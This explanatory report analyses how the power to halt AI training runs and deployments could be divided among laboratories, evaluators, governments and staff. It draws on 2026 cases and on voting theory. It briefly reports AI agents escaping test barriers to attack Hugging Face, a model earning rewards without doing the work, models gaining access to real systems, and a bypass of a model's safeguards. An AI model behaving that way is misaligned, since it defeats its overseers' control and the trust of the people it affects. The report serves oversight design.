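# Dividing the power to pause AI training runs and deployments among several parties

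## What is a halt, and why divide the power to order one?

In AI governance, a halt is an enforced stop to a training run (the process that produces a model) or a deployment (the use of a finished model). A halt can be temporary, in which case there must be a rule for who may lift it and on what evidence.

In two prominent cases in 2026, a single body decided to order a halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, paused part of its own training for two weeks. Its competitor Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer after an order from the US government, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The power could instead be divided among laboratories, outside evaluators, governments and laboratory staff. Each would hold a vote, and a halt would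 take effect once enough of them agreed.

### What there is to stop

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from enormous quantities of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the pretraining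 of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which took 54 days on 16,384 chips.

The difference between the two stages matters to anyone with the power to order a halt, because a model in reinforcement learning can do damage before anyone deploys it. A model in pretraining only absorbs data, while one in reinforcement learning produces outputs throughout and, if its tasks involve software, may run code and use tools as it learns. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks while it hardened its research environments.

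A training run can resume after a halt because the software regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the run's state. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, a checkpoint for a reinforcement learning run on 512 chips contains the model's weights, the optimiser's state (running averages that steer each adjustment to the weights), the state of the random-number generators and a count of completed steps. The handbook recommends saving a checkpoint every five to ten minutes.

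Engineers need checkpoints even if nobody orders a halt, because hardware breaks. By the handbook's estimate, a five-day run of that size will have 15 to 30 failures. Wan and colleagues describe a job at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, that used 1,000 chips and went through 28 separate runs in ten days. Across the company's platform, staff deliberately interrupted training 9,582 times in three months, mostly to change code or test new settings. Stopping a training run is therefore ordinary work, but it loses time. The chips sit idle, the machines must reload files that are often terabytes in size, and the run must repeat whatever it did after the last save.

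Checkpoints also make a halt easy to undo. Anyone with a copy of the latest checkpoint, the training code and data, and enough chips can continue the run elsewhere, so an effective halt has to cover the saved files as well as the machines.

A halt also has to cover all the machines, because stopping only some of them may not stop the job. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on the performance of pretraining systems, notes that the chips work in such close step that one failure can bring down the entire job. But the recovery software in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* can drop a failed machine, share out its work and continue with the rest in under two minutes, and it could deal with a partial halt in the same way.

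Once training ends, the model goes into use. Each time it answers a question or carries out a task it performs inference, meaning that it applies its weights without changing them. A developer may deploy a model externally, to customers, or internally, for its own staff and research. What a halt can achieve depends mostly on where the weights are:

- **Hosted models.** The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers reach the model over the internet. The developer can switch it off for everyone. Anthropic did so in June 2026 and left its other models running.
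- **Released weights.** Anyone may download the model and run it on their own machines. No recall is possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined one can keep a private copy or find it elsewhere. A halt has to come before the release or not at all. Theft of a closed model's weights would create much the same problem.
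- **Internal use.** The developer can stop this as easily as it stops a public service. Outsiders often know little about it, though, and nobody can vote to halt a deployment they have not heard of.

Even a complete halt does not reverse what a model has already done. This is a particular concern with agents, which act through software tools instead of only producing text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machinery, notes that sent messages, placed orders, payments and altered records remain after an agent stops. Instructions the agent issued before the halt may still be carried out afterward.

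### Where a halt can take hold

Ordering a halt is separate from carrying it out. Perez identifies six sites where someone could interrupt a running agent, from the model down to the power supply, and different firms typically control them. The lower sites also matter for training runs. The table groups the sites by who would have to act.

| Point of control | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What it leaves open |
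|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's tools and accounts | The customer who deploys the agent | Cuts the agent off from other systems | The agent's program may retry or find another route |
| The laboratory's own systems | The laboratory | Ends the training job, or stops the model from answering | The laboratory keeps the weights and checkpoints and can start again |
| Rented servers | The cloud operator | Takes away the machines | The work can move to another operator |
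| The data centre | Its owner, or the electricity utility | Cuts the power | Logs may be lost, and copies elsewhere keep running |
| The chip | The chip maker or a regulator | Withholds the processors | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not what the chips do afterwards |

A laboratory that owns its data centres controls several of these rows at once. However, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that most AI developers rent computing power, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market outside China. They argue that hardware is the most promising place to apply control, because suppliers can count and withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained weights are easy to copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) builds on the same reasoning to propose a worldwide "Compute Pause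 Button" for training runs above an agreed size. The button is only a design, and the paper acknowledges that it depends on political will and on safeguards that are not yet mature.

The small number of cloud operators makes power harder to divide. According to Sastry and colleagues, most major developers of large models either belonged to one of the three companies or had a computing partnership with one. A laboratory and its cloud operator may be separate firms, each with its own means of halting a system, and still share the same interests, so giving each a vote could count one interest twice.

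### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever holds the power to halt can fail to use it when a halt is warranted (a missed stop) or use it when a halt is unwarranted (a false stop).

Both errors occur with much simpler machines. Perez describes a man who fell on a Boston-area subway escalator in February 2026 and became trapped by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once worried about the opposite error, so it avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider had been strangled.

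With AI it is also harder to tell whether halting or waiting would be the mistake. People can see the danger on an escalator, but evidence that a new model is harmful takes time to collect, while AI capabilities change quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": acting early may prove useless or harmful, and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases he retained, nothing stopped the system. In some of those cases nobody had the technical means to intervene, so the figure is not a rate of missed stops. It also can't show that missed stops outnumber false ones, because a catalogue of harms caused by AI would not normally include a harmless system that somebody switched off.

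False stops and missed stops do different kinds of harm. A false stop in training mostly causes delay, though the delay can be substantial. Two weeks would have lengthened the 54-day Llama 3 run by about a quarter. A false stop in deployment immediately hurts people who rely on the service. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. A missed stop may do no harm if the danger never materialises, but it may also lead to something that no later halt can repair, such as the release of dangerous weights. This is a reason to tolerate some false stops, at least in training, but hardly a reason to let anyone halt anything at will.

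A sole holder of the power can commit either error. In an invented case of a missed stop, a laboratory is five weeks into a reinforcement learning run that only its chief executive may halt. The monitoring system correctly reports that the model has tried to reach a machine outside its test environment. But she has promised investors a spring launch, and a halt would delay the work by a month, so she persuades herself that the alert is a logging fault and lets the run continue. Her error comes from self-interest. Pressure could have caused the same error, if a minister had telephoned to say that the country's best laboratory must not fall behind. So could a simple mistake, if an engineer had misread the log.

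A false stop is a halt to a sound run. A bug in the monitoring system might produce the same alert, and she would lose three weeks to an unnecessary halt. An official who favours a competitor might threaten to cancel a contract unless she stops. Or she might want an excuse to end a project that belongs to a rival inside the company.

Giving the power to the minister would change the motives but not remove the problem. The minister does not need the spring launch, but may want publicity and knows much less about the training run. An outside evaluator has fees and a reputation to protect, and staff may hold shares in the company.

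### The design goal

Dividing the power is meant to make both errors harder for any one party to commit. Sastry and colleagues have already listed multiparty control over risky training runs as a possible enforcement method, though they noted that they disagreed about which of the methods on their list would be desirable.

Suppose that each party holds one seat, meaning one vote. The stop quorum is the number of seats whose agreement is enough to order a halt. A successful arrangement meets three conditions together:

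1. If a stop quorum agrees, the halt happens, whoever objects.
2. No party can force a halt alone.
3. No party can block a halt alone.

The smallest arrangement that works is two votes out of three. With only two parties, either one vote is enough, which breaks the second condition, or both are necessary, which breaks the third. In the invented case, the laboratory, an evaluator and a government would each have one vote. The chief executive could still convince herself that a logging fault is to blame, but the other two could read the log and halt the run over her objection. The official who favours a competitor would have to convince another party to vote for a halt.

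Mistakes are harder to guard against. Two parties are less likely than one to misread an alert if they look at separate evidence, but if all three rely on the laboratory's monitoring system, a bug in it can mislead them all. A quorum also does not protect against two parties who collude.

People often use "veto" and "kill switch" loosely for any power over a halt, but neither meets all three conditions. A veto lets one party block a decision. If every party has a veto over halts, a halt requires unanimity, and the party with the most to lose from stopping can keep the run going. That rule is good at preventing false stops but makes missed ones more likely. An emergency button has the opposite weakness. The international standard for emergency stops on machinery, which Perez cites, calls for a stop that "a single human action" can start, so anyone within reach can prevent a disaster or cause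 a needless stop. That trade-off makes sense on an escalator, where the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe, but it makes less sense where the parties compete with each other and disagree about the evidence.

The meaning of "veto" also depends on what the parties are voting on. If a run may continue only while every party permits it, any party can stop the run alone by refusing permission, so a veto over continuing works as an emergency stop button. Any proposal that promises a party "a veto" therefore has to specify what happens by default when the parties fail to agree.

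The three conditions apply to carrying out the halt as well as to voting on it. In the invented case, the evaluator and the government may outvote the laboratory two to one, but if only the laboratory's engineers can end the job, the laboratory can block the halt by doing nothing. A cloud operator could likewise block a halt by ignoring the order, or impose one alone by shutting down the job without an order. Perez argues that different parties can hold legal authority and technical control, as long as the law requires whoever has the control to maintain it and to use it when ordered. A party that expects to lose the vote could still disobey, so to meet the third condition, a design has to make the halt work without that party's cooperation.

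## Who can halt a training run or deployment today?

Laboratories and governments halted or delayed several leading models in 2026. In nearly every case one organisation decided, and anyone who disagreed could only object afterwards.

### Laboratories that stop themselves

OpenAI's pause followed an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents got around the barriers between them and began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later.

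Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research machines in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning applied to its latest models meant for deployment. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports a further pause. The company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy (the Preparedness Framework), so it paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on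 September 1.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

In its announcements, OpenAI wrote only that "we" had paused the work, without naming who decided. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI may have followed this process here, and it isn't clear whether anyone inside the company objected. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but mentioned no role for them in deciding whether to continue work on it.

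OpenAI also judged its own compliance. The Preparedness Framework, as Perez quotes it, commits the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, declared on September 1 that Astra was Critical and its safeguards sufficient, and released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company may well have been right about the safeguards, but it had set the threshold itself and decided both when the model crossed it and when the safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

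Still, the pause is evidence that a laboratory will sometimes stop itself. OpenAI had commercial reasons to continue, and by its own account the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The first stoppages followed a breach that outsiders had already discovered, but the Astra pause was based on the company's own test results, which it could have kept private.

OpenAI has since adopted a standing rule for halts. Automated monitors watch reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of its stronger models, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

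Under this rule, doubt leads to a halt. That would have made things harder for the chief executive in the invented case, who persuaded herself that an alert was a logging fault. But OpenAI has not explained what happens if the teams disagree. Any one team can force a pause if all three must agree that an alert is false, but can block a pause if one team is enough to dismiss the alert. Either way, all three answer to the same management, and about an hour may pass before anything stops.

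Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described several halts of its own. After incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems, the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Earlier, in February, it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the work. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Perez notes that Anthropic disclosed neither the February nor the April measure at the time, so no outsider could have supported or opposed them.

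Anthropic also admitted to a failure similar to the missed stop in the invented case. Its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the US government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable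 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including some from competitors, could reproduce the exploit.

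If those tests were sound, this was a false stop. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that, but it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. As Perez points out, the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders can't weigh its reasons against the company's.

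Anthropic could object to the order but not delay it. It complied, but argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the process to be fair, transparent and set out in statute.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint testing.

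No published restart rule (a rule on who may lift a halt, and on what evidence) set these terms in advance, so Anthropic had to work out its return with the government that had stopped it. That gives officials a great deal of leverage, whether or not they used it here.

### A delay by request

The government took a softer approach with OpenAI. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called the arrangement voluntary, while DW quoted it as saying that this sort of process should not "become the long-term default". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the broad release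 followed on July 9, about two weeks after the limited preview began.

Formally, this delay needed two parties to agree, since the White House could only ask and OpenAI could refuse. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. However, the request came less than two weeks after the same government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, which must have made refusal look risky. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also weakened the official's claim by describing the work on Fable 5 as an effort to "analyze and approve" it, in a post quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

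### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give the government explicit power to order a halt. They complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill to require kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need the agreement of either.

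The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from large AI systems, meaning those whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. Each company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut a system down. The secretary could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

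- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors say it addresses both the attack on Hugging Face and the Fable 5 affair, but it is not clear that it covers either. The attack began inside a test. A lawyer could argue that it stopped being one when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment, but this is disputable. The Fable 5 bypass does not clearly fit any of the four triggers. A person had found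 a way to make the model do something its safeguards should have blocked, and no harm was reported. However, the phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" is broad enough that a determined secretary could apply it to quite minor misbehaviour.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Ignoring an order for 18 days, as long as the export controls on Fable 5 lasted, would therefore cost at most $360 million, which a very large company might be willing to pay.

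The bill sets no date or test for lifting an order to halt, though it requires the company to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it has complied. Aviation regulators have handled this better. Perez describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and then specified the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

The bill also doesn't mention training runs. Reinforcement learning involves inference, so an order to stop inference might also stop some training, but the bill's text is unclear on this. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have explicitly required developers to be able to shut down the training of a covered model as well as the model itself.

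Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* adds that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents are covered. The bill was with a House subcommittee in early October 2026, according to Perez. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

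### Other legal powers

The European Union already has a comparable power over deployment. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind that OpenAI and Anthropic build. It can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power applies to a model's presence on the market. On Perez's reading, it gives no public authority the right to interrupt a running system. The Act requires a stop button or similar procedure in "high-risk" systems, but leaves private parties in control of it.

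South Korea gives this power to more officials. The head of any central government agency may require a company to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The power is not divided among these officials, because each can act without the others, so a mistake by one of them can cause an unwarranted shutdown.

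Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, though he thinks the collection is probably incomplete. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop something or to be able to stop it, and these cover running systems, services or market availability, not the training of new models. The voluntary policies of Anthropic and OpenAI provide for delaying or halting development, while Google DeepMind's, also voluntary, provides only for withholding deployment. Many of the forty documents let the regulated company decide whether the conditions for a halt have been met, as OpenAI did with Astra.

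Anthropic has circulated a proposal in Congress that would make the courts a second decision-maker. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would have made an order like the one in June much harder to issue, because the government would have had to defend its evidence before the halt. It would also have slowed a justified halt. Perez considers courts and agencies least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

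### What stops harmful systems in practice

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database is the broadest evidence on whether anyone uses their legal powers. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately record what stopped each system and what could have stopped it. He settled their disagreements using rules he wrote after reviewing a sample of 200 incidents.

Something did stop the system in 241 incidents:

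| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the other 972 incidents, somebody had the means and the authority to stop the system but did not. These are the closest thing in the data to a count of missed stops, but Perez did not record whether those people knew enough to act. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) was missing.

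The pattern reversed for agents and other autonomous systems, where technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. This result matters more for the future than the overall figure, because leading laboratories are now building agents. Giving several parties a vote would achieve little if nobody had a working way to stop the system.

The numbers are uncertain. Claude and Codex agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60 percent on what could have stopped it. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five. He also treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, which inflates the 506 if one thinks the real obstacle is detecting them. His scheme has no category for decisions that several parties made together, so it can't show whether shared decisions work better or worse than the ones in the table.

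### Measured against the design goal

None of the powers described here lets a quorum impose a halt while keeping any single party from forcing or blocking one.

| Power | Who decides | How a developer can resist | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own halt | The laboratory | Not applicable | Training and deployment |
| The June 2026 directive | The US government | Protest after complying | Foreign nationals' access; in practice, everyone's |
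| The GPT-5.6 request | The White House asks and the company agrees | Refuse | A release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Petition the secretary or a court while the order stands | Systems in use |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Refuse and risk a fine | A model's availability in the EU |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, if the government applies | Contest the evidence first | A model |

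Anthropic's draft comes closest to preventing one outside party from forcing a halt, because the government would have to apply for one and a court would have to approve it. But this also lets either of them block a halt. The GPT-5.6 delay likewise required two parties to agree, the government and the developer, and the developer has the most to lose from a halt.

In the United States, a laboratory can withdraw its own deployed model, and the government has shown that it can force a withdrawal, so either can stop the model alone. This gives some protection against failing to stop a model that should be stopped, but very little against stopping one needlessly. Training has less protection, because the laboratory alone decides whether to halt a run and none of the outside powers in the table clearly covers training. A run could therefore continue if the laboratory's leadership misreads the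 evidence or prefers not to act on it.

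## Which voting rules keep one party from forcing or blocking a halt?

Under the simplest voting rule, each seat has one vote and any k of the n seats can order a halt. A single seat can force a halt only if k is 1, and can block one only if k is n, because the other n − 1 seats are then too few to order it. To prevent both, k must be at least 2 and at most n − 1, so the smallest workable arrangement is two votes out of three.

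This arithmetic assumes that each seat acts independently. If up to f seats might collude, they must not be able to reach the quorum alone, so k must be at least f + 1. The other n − f seats must be able to reach it without them, so k can be at most n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2f + 1, which means five seats to withstand any two colluders and seven to withstand any three. The upper limit also covers seats that don't respond, because an evaluator who misses the call adds nothing to the quorum, just like one who votes no.

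### Stopping and refusing to continue

Voting theorists call rules of this kind simple games. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The topology of simple games*, define a simple game as a set of players and a rule that classifies every possible group of players, called a coalition, as winning or losing. The one restriction is that adding members to a winning coalition can't make it lose. Here the players are the seats, and a coalition wins if its votes are enough to order a halt.

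A shared halt has to avoid the players that the theory calls passers, vetoers and dictators. A passer wins in any coalition, even alone, so it can force a halt. A vetoer belongs to every winning coalition, so nobody can order a halt without it. A dictator is both. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic were each passers over Fable 5, since either could take it away from customers.

*Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) defines a blocking coalition as one whose refusal leaves the remaining members unable to win. Under a k-of-n rule, blocking takes n − k + 1 seats. Every simple game also has a dual game, whose winning coalitions are the blocking coalitions of the original.

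A run can continue until the parties issue a stop order, or it can halt by default unless they sign a renewal. If renewal needs signatures from r of the n seats, the run halts when at least n − r + 1 seats refuse to sign. Every renewal rule is therefore also a stopping rule, its dual, with a quorum of n − r + 1. If all seven of seven seats must sign, every signer is a passer for the halt, because one refusal is enough to stop the run. If only one signature is needed, any signer can keep the run going alone, and a halt takes seven refusals.

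Some existing proposals let any one party force a halt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to control AI chips, describes two schemes in which every party must approve a large training run before it begins. Sastry and colleagues, who discuss sharing control of a "start switch" through digital votes and vetoes, warn that this could give each party with a veto enormous power. A third scheme in the review would require approval from either all or a majority of a set of governments. With seven governments, stopping the chips would take one refusal if approval had to be unanimous and four if it required a majority.

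In some settings, one refusal should be enough to call a halt. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rocket launch, where the controllers poll each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. That works because everyone in the poll wants the launch to succeed and none of them works for a rival company.

Stop orders and renewals always give the same result only if everybody votes. Suppose three of seven members want to halt a run, three want to continue and one doesn't answer. The run continues if a halt needs four stop votes, but halts if continuing needs four renewal signatures. Perez sees renewal as a partial remedy for rules that let a company judge its own compliance, but adds that how well it works depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence.

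### Seven seats

Suppose an arrangement has seven seats: two for laboratories, two for evaluators, two for governments and one for laboratory staff. Its designers want to prevent any two seat holders from forcing or blocking a halt. With f = 2 and n = 7, the stop quorum must be 3, 4 or 5.

| Votes needed for a halt (k) | Seats needed to block a halt, or to renew (8 − k) | What any two seats can do | What the laboratories and staff can do together |
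|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Force | Force |
| 2 | 6 | Force | Force |
| 3 | 5 | Neither | Force |
| 4 | 4 | Neither | Neither |
| 5 | 3 | Neither | Block |
| 6 | 2 | Block | Block |
| 7 | 1 | Block | Block |

The last column covers the possibility that staff side with their employers, perhaps because they own shares. The laboratories and staff then form a bloc of three, and only a quorum of four (k = 4) still keeps that bloc from forcing or blocking a halt. The bloc could force a halt by itself if the quorum were three, and could block one if the quorum were five, because the other four seats would be a vote short. The same is true of any other bloc of three, such as staff and evaluators.

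Even then, the bloc can keep a run going with only one ally, because a halt it opposes needs the agreement of both evaluators and both governments.

### Weighted votes

Designers could also give some parties more votes than others, but vote counts can be a misleading measure of power. Suppose a laboratory has 4 votes, an evaluator 3 and a government 2, and a halt needs 5. Any two of them can order a halt and none can do so alone, so this is equivalent to a two-out-of-three rule, as Valentiner and Volić point out. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which three voters have weights of 49, 49 and 2 and the threshold is 51. Again any two can win, so the voter with 2 has as much power as the others. If the threshold rises to 52, that voter can no longer affect the outcome and each of the other two has a veto.

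The voting threshold can determine whether a party with most of the votes can force a decision or only block it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note, proposes that a group of democracies jointly build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Deployment decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. The US could not make those decisions alone, but it could block them, because everyone else together would have only 48 percent.

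The same proposal would give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres, to guard against a US takeover. If each leader could use them alone, there would be nine passers. A single project could therefore have a dictator for ordinary decisions, a vetoer over deployment and nine parties able to shut everything down.

### Votes from several groups

Weights can't express every reasonable rule. Suppose the two evaluators together may order a halt, and so may the two governments, but one evaluator and one government may not. The evaluators' combined weight must reach the threshold, and so must the governments', so the four weights total at least twice the threshold. But the four parties can also be split into two mixed pairs, each of which must fall short, so the same weights total less than twice the threshold. Valentiner and Volić use this contradiction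 to show that some simple games can't be represented by weights.

Requiring a proposal to pass several weighted votes avoids this problem. *Are weighted games sufficiently good for binary voting?* (2020) cites a theorem that any simple game can be written as a finite set of weighted votes, all of which a proposal must pass. The Council of the European Union combines three such votes in its qualified majority rule, according to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025).

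A rule that requires at least one vote from every group, so that no single interest can dominate, also lets any group block a halt if all its members refuse. In the seven-seat example, the staff seat is a group of one, so it could veto any halt alone. The two laboratories could also keep any run going by both refusing, although the designers had set out to prevent any pair from blocking.

Putting the seats most likely to vote together in the same group works better. The laboratories and staff could form one group, the evaluators another and the governments a third, with a halt needing three votes from at least two groups. The laboratories and staff then can't force a halt, because all their votes come from one group. They can't block one either, because any three of the four other seats are enough. A quorum of three is therefore safe against this bloc, which it wasn't when the rule only counted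 votes. The drawback is a greater risk of false stops, since two governments and one evaluator could halt a run that everyone else thought was sound. Three seats could also halt a run that the other four would immediately vote to restart, so this arrangement needs a separate restart rule.

### Measuring influence

A power index measures how often a voter can change the result. To calculate the Banzhaf index, one counts the combinations of the other voters' votes in which a given voter's choice decides the outcome, then divides that count by the sum of these counts for all voters.

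Suppose the laboratories and staff vote their three seats as a bloc under the plain four-vote rule. The four outsiders can vote in 16 ways, and the bloc decides the outcome in the 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 of them where one, two or three outsiders favour a halt. An outsider decides the outcome only if the other players cast exactly three votes for a halt. That happens in 2 of 16 ways, when the bloc votes yes and the other three outsiders vote no, or the reverse. The total is 14 + (4 × 2) = 22 decisive votes, and the bloc has 14 of them, or 64 percent, with 43 percent of the seats.

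The table gives the results for this rule and the two grouped ones. In the last row, all seven seats vote independently.

| Rule for a halt | Most powerful player | Share of seats | Banzhaf index | Index of each other seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any four votes | Laboratories and staff as a bloc | 43% | 64% | 9% |
| Three votes from at least two of three groups | Laboratories and staff as a bloc | 43% | 38% | 15% |
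| At least one vote from each of four groups | Staff | 14% | 33% | 11% |

Grouping the seats by interest cuts the bloc's influence to slightly less than its share of the seats, but requiring a vote from everyone gives a single staff seat a third of the power.

The other common measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, counts how often each player turns a coalition from losing to winning when players join one at a time, in every possible order. For the plain four-vote rule it gives the bloc 60 percent and each outsider 10 percent, so the two measures nearly agree. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* relays a distinction between voting power as influence over the outcome, which the Banzhaf index measures, and voting power as a share of the winnings, which suits the Shapley–Shubik index. A halt has no winnings to divide, so the Banzhaf index seems the better fit.

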